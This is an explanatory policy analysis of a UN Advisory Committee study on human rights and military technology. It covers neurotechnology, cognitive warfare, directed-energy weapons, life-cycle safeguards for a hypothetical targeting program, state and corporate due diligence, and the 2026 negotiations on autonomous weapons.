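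Human enhancement includes drugs, implants and devices that improve soldiers' physical or mental abilities. Armies have given soldiers stimulants for generations, but brain–computer interfaces, which carry signals between the brain and a machine, are much less developed. According to UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, much of the military research is still limited to laboratories in a few countries. Steering drones by thought is among the more probable uses. Commanders' use of implants to influence soldiers' behaviour remains speculative.

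The main rights that military neurotechnology puts at risk are privacy, health, and physical and mental integrity. The Committee, which published *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* in 2024, is particularly concerned about consent (paragraph 37). A soldier who expects to lose a posting for refusing an implant can hardly consent freely, and the army may keep the soldier's brain data after he or she leaves. Interrogators could also misuse neurotechnology in ways that amount to torture even without physical violence (paragraph 36). But UNIDIR notes that neurotechnology shows promise for treating lost limbs and brain injuries, so a ban on all military uses would harm wounded soldiers.

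UNIDIR also reports hopes that these devices will help soldiers keep pace with fast-moving automated systems. That could give an operator more time to question the choice of target. But if the device fed the software's conclusions directly into the operator's brain, it would be harder to tell whether he was checking them.

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to control an opponent's thoughts and perceptions in order to influence decisions (paragraph 43). The Committee treats it as a present danger, particularly AI-assisted deception, which increasingly reaches civilians (paragraph 44). Disinformation is in use, but the evidence for direct interference with the brain is much weaker. In *Cognitive warfare*, Devidal (2026), a policy adviser at the ICRC, finds no agreed definition of the term and considers real cases difficult to identify with certainty. Devidal gives the hypothetical example of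 attackers who spread false news of an imminent attack while using a sound cannon to panic a crowd.

The Committee lists privacy, freedom of opinion and expression, access to truthful information, mental integrity and non-discrimination as the rights at risk. In this passage it does not mention freedom of thought, which Devidal includes and which states may never suspend. That right offers the best objection to direct interference with the brain, but it is harder to apply to ordinary propaganda. Humanitarian law also has no general ban on deceiving an enemy. A state might also deny that it owes human rights duties to a foreign public it reaches only through the internet.

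Directed-energy weapons use lasers, microwaves or other concentrated energy instead of projectiles. The Committee says they have moved beyond theory, though their full deployment remains uncertain (paragraph 56). The US Navy had a working laser weapon aboard a ship in the Persian Gulf in 2014. These weapons can burn or blind people and cause severe pain, which threatens the rights to health, physical integrity and even life. A protocol to the CCW bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban a laser that is built to shoot down drones but accidentally blinds a bystander, so the bystander's protection depends on the general rules of precaution and proportionality.

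## Life-cycle safeguards, due diligence and the call for binding rules

Designers, testers and buyers usually determine much of a military technology's risk before an operator can take precautions. The Advisory Committee therefore wants human rights safeguards at every stage of the technology's life, from design and training to deployment, use and disposal (paragraph 66). This life-cycle approach gives responsibilities to many people who work away from the battlefield, including company engineers and the officials who buy their products.

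### One targeting program from design to disposal

Suppose a company makes software that recognises lorries in traffic-camera footage. An army pays the company to adapt it to find lorry-mounted rocket launchers in drone footage. The first version marks suspected launchers for a human operator. A later version lets the drone attack them without waiting for approval.

The Committee wants developers to assess the effects on human rights while they are still designing the product (paragraphs 67 and 68). A program that looks for lorries can affect privacy, for example, because drone footage also shows people's homes and who visits them. Engineers can easily make the program discard everything except vehicles at the design stage, but this becomes much harder once the army has built other tools that use the footage. The Committee also wants legal reviewers to take part in the design (paragraph 32).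 A lawyer involved early could ask the engineers to make the program leave doubtful vehicles unmarked, while one who first sees the finished program can do little except approve or reject it.

The Committee leaves open whether some technologies, including those in autonomous weapons, can ever fully meet human rights standards (paragraph 68), so an assessment must be able to end in a decision not to build the product. The Committee also warns that the rush to market often leads developers to play down risks (paragraph 61). The company should therefore do its assessment before it signs the contract, when refusing is easiest.

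Testers need footage of the vehicles that civilians in the war zone drive. A program trained on footage of European motorways may have had no examples of a water tanker with pipes strapped along its roof, which could look like a launcher from above. The Committee's request for tests on varied groups of people (paragraph 72) should extend to vehicles, because the people who depend on water tankers are often those the war has displaced.

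Once the army fields the program, strict legal standards should ensure human control, transparency and accountability (paragraph 71). The Committee wants states to regulate according to risk, with tighter rules or bans for the most dangerous technologies (paragraph 72). The version of the program that attacks by itself carries a higher risk, even though it may share nearly all its code with the other version, so the army shouldn't treat the change as a routine software update. While the program is in use, auditors should keep checking its results for bias (paragraph 73).

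When the army retires the program and its drones, it should dispose of hazardous parts safely, protect sensitive data and prevent unlicensed sales of surplus equipment (paragraph 74). These safeguards suit drones better than software, because an army can count and destroy its drones, but the company may still hold a copy of the trained program and sell it to a police force abroad unless the contract forbids this. Protecting data can also conflict with accountability. If the army deletes all its footage, it protects the people who appear in it, but the family of a dead tanker driver loses the evidence. The Committee wants both privacy and effective remedies but does not say how long armies should keep such records. A sealed archive that only investigators could open would be a reasonable compromise.

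The Committee also considers the environmental harm from AI, which uses a great deal of energy, water to cool data centres, and nickel, cobalt and graphite in manufacturing (paragraphs 24 and 82). It sees this as a long-term risk to the right to a healthy environment and calls for disclosure and monitoring. It gives no figures for military AI, so it is hard to tell whether the lorry program's impact is significant compared with that of the fuel the army's aircraft burn. The program might save fuel by shortening searches. Disclosure would make its overall effect easier to judge.

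### Software that changes after its review

Legal reviewers approve a particular version of a weapon. If the lorry program keeps learning from new footage, the army may soon be using a version they have not reviewed. The Committee notes that autonomous weapons interact with their surroundings, so states must test them in many scenarios and examine the data behind their algorithms (paragraph 32). It also says that states must assess a technology continuously (paragraph 58), but it does not say how large a change should trigger a new review.

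A trigger that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise in errors. Suppose the approved version wrongly marks 0.5% of civilian lorries as launchers, and each monthly update adds 0.2 percentage points. The army calls the reviewers back only if an update raises the error rate by more than 0.5 points over the previous month's version. No update does, yet after ten months the program wrongly marks 2.5% of civilian lorries, five times the approved rate. If the army had compared each update with the approved version, the third would have triggered a review.

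The army could stop the program from learning, but the program might then miss launchers once the enemy started disguising them as bakery vans. A better arrangement is to let a copy learn, test it and install it only after approval. Testing and approval take time, and an army at war may not want to wait.

The first version of the program might escape legal review, because the duty to review covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and an army could argue that software that only advises an operator is none of these. Reviewers would then not see the program until the army wanted it to attack by itself, years after the engineers had chosen the data.

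### What states and companies owe

Due diligence legally requires a state to make a serious effort to prevent violations by others, such as companies and armed groups, but not to succeed (paragraph 16). The Committee says a state can be held responsible only if it had the means to prevent or stop the violation and knew, or should have known, of the risk (paragraph 58).

Suppose an armed group buys the lorry program from a dealer and uses it to attack aid convoys. A state that had export inspectors and had been warned about the dealer would be responsible for ignoring the warning, but a poor state with no inspectors and no warning would probably not be responsible. Because the second condition includes what a state should have known, a state can't avoid responsibility simply because its ministry didn't ask about the dealer.

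The Committee says that a state may be responsible for the consequences of private conduct if it failed to prevent, regulate or investigate that conduct (paragraph 60). More precisely, the state is responsible for its own failure, not for the armed group's attack. A state that exercises due diligence is still responsible for what its own soldiers do with the program.

If a state's duty depends on its means, the states with the weakest controls will have the lightest duties, and dealers may prefer to work in those states. The Committee urges every state to adopt national strategies and regulations quickly (paragraph 83), and asks states that can reduce the harm to share knowledge and give technical assistance (paragraph 89).

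A company's human rights due diligence is a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to human rights. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which apply to companies of any size (paragraph 65). As Joris and colleagues point out, the responsibility does not depend on what states do. It also includes respect for humanitarian law.

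The lorry company would first ask which army wants the program and for which war. It could write limits into the contract, follow up reports of mistaken strikes, and withhold updates if the army ignored the limits. Companies often maintain military technology and train its users (paragraph 64), which gives them more influence than a firm that only delivers rifles.

The Guiding Principles are not binding, although the Committee sometimes writes as if they were (paragraph 70). The Committee asks states to impose duties on companies by law. A defence ministry can act faster by refusing to buy from a company that skips the checks. Joris and colleagues complain that diplomats have paid little attention to such conditions in public procurement.

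The UN's expert group on business and human rights has found that arms companies often neglect due diligence, particularly over how customers use their products in conflicts (paragraph 65). An elected government with access to intelligence is often better placed than a company to judge a particular strike, but the company knows more about its program's errors. In a report on arms transfers, the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2025), concluded that they "are not a human rights-free zone". A government export licence does not remove the company's responsibility.

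### Checking what armies keep secret

Outsiders can check very little of this if the army classifies the program. The Committee wants companies to reduce secrecy as far as possible through disclosure and independent verification (paragraph 90). If defence secrecy restricts tests for severe risks, the Committee says companies should coordinate with national authorities before releasing the product (paragraph 91). This safeguard is weak when the national authority is the ministry that ordered the program.

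More ambitiously, the Committee proposes that independent bodies lead assessments of the risks and human rights effects of every type of new military technology (paragraph 88). It suggests national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor rights in their own countries. It recommends that states then use the results to prevent harm and suspend high-risk technologies. To support giving these institutions an important role, the Committee cites a submission from the NHRI Digital Rights Alliance, a network of such institutions from 24 countries (paragraph 17). The institutions have an interest in being given that role, but they are likely to be more independent than a defence ministry.

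Many national human rights institutions would struggle to carry out these assessments. When India's National Human Rights Commission receives a complaint against the armed forces, it can only ask the government for a report and make recommendations. The Committee wants states to strengthen these institutions (paragraph 83), but they would also need security clearance, engineers and a legal right to inspect the programs they assess. Assessing every type of technology would probably overwhelm them, so it would make sense to begin with systems that help to select targets.

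The Committee hopes that these assessments will also ensure public participation. This is harder, because an enemy could use a published list of the lorry program's weaknesses to disguise a launcher. A team with clearance could test the program in private and publish only its conclusions. The public would have to trust the team, but that is still better than trusting the buyer. States could take the same approach to the legal reviews that the Committee asks them to share (paragraph 85), by sharing the method without the test results.

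### How far the call for regulation goes

The Committee makes two different demands for regulation. Each differs somewhat from the approach under discussion in the CCW and from the treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted by 2026, both of which the Committee describes in paragraph 33.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Legal form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 86 | Technologies with a high risk of misuse, abuse or irreparable harm | Binding or other effective measures, which states should consider | None |
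| Paragraph 87 | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Clear binding rules, national or international | None |
| Two-tier approach | Autonomous weapons that conflict with humanitarian law, with regulation of the rest | Disputed | None agreed |
| Secretary-General's proposal | Lethal autonomous weapons that lack human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, with regulation of the rest | Treaty | 2026 |

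Paragraph 86 extends to mass surveillance and to technologies that threaten the body or mind, but it is weak because states could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. It also sets no threshold for a high risk of misuse, which matters because almost any drone could be misused.

In paragraph 87, the Committee says that states must ensure that nobody develops or deploys an autonomous weapon unless it operates under meaningful human control. This demand is much firmer, though it does not mention a treaty. It is also hard to apply during development, because control depends partly on where and for how long an army uses the weapon. Developers can build in limits on time and area, but they cannot decide where a commander will send the weapon.

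The Secretary-General's ban is narrower than the one in paragraph 87. A weapon that hunted warships without supervision, far from any civilians, might comply with humanitarian law and so be regulated rather than banned. Paragraph 87 would forbid it unless limits set in advance counted as meaningful control.

The first tier of the two-tier approach, a list of prohibited weapons, would be useful even if those weapons are already illegal, because it would save states from arguing over each one after it had killed someone. The second tier could add limits that the law doesn't yet spell out.

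### The Council and the June exchange

The Council did little with the study at the session where it received it. The overview in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixtieth Regular Session after Adopting 35 Resolutions* (2025) lists no resolution on military technology. The Council took note of the reports of two of the Committee's sessions, which are separate from the study. The Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, took note of the study itself but maintained its objection that human rights law does not govern the subject.

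In a speech to the Council on 15 June 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to regulate autonomous weapons. Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* quotes Türk as saying that the UN had warned against these weapons "for many years", so the speech is poor evidence that the study changed anything.

The same day, governments began a three-day exchange in Geneva on military AI as a whole. The UN General Assembly had called for it in resolution 80/58, which recognises that human rights law applies to military AI. According to Joris and colleagues, most delegations agreed that it applies, which makes India's position look isolated. But the delegations spent far more time on humanitarian law and mentioned privacy and freedom of expression only in passing. They largely treated data as a technical input, without asking whether its collection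 was lawful.

Joris and colleagues work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which campaign on these rights, so they had reason to notice the omission. They also offer an innocent explanation: the UN's disarmament office ran the meeting, and most of the invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law. Most of the large technology companies that supply armies took no active part.

They argue that states should build on existing rules for civilian AI, including a 2024 General Assembly resolution against using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Because that resolution expressly concerns non-military AI, it is more useful as a model than as a precedent. The exchange ended with a general wish to continue talking, but no agreement on the next step.

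### The November conference

The CCW talks had a firmer timetable. Their expert group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and its chair reported that it had adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The decision on whether to negotiate rested with the treaty's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November.

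The conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel mainly argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. If an army used a program that could not distinguish tanker lorries from launchers, the attacks might well be unlawful under existing law. Opponents of a treaty can add that definitions written now may soon be out of date.

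The ICRC reports that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. This partly supports opponents of a new treaty, since it shows armies exercising restraint without one. But the ICRC also sees armies loosening their limits on where and against what they use such weapons. Existing law requires feasible precautions but sets no specific limits on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, and a treaty could set them.

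Halfway through the conference, 98 States supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Guterres asked for one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

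But the CCW decides by consensus, so 98 states could not outvote one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts will report back in 2028.

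*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that supporters such as Brazil and Austria accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing. The Secretary-General's deadline will therefore pass without a treaty. The mandate is a small step, although Switzerland's foreign ministry, quoted by Ziegler, calls it "a significant step forward". The experts may now draft an instrument instead of its elements, but they have no instruction to make it binding, and any state can still block the result.

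According to Stanciuc, the decision places the future instrument under humanitarian law. The Advisory Committee had asked states to bring human rights law into the expert group (paragraph 84). States can still do so, but little in the mandate supports it. Neither Løvold nor Joris and colleagues mention the Committee's study in their accounts of the 2026 meetings.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one outside the CCW. States agreed bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but its supporters could write it without either country's consent and extend it to the police and border forces that the CCW largely leaves out.
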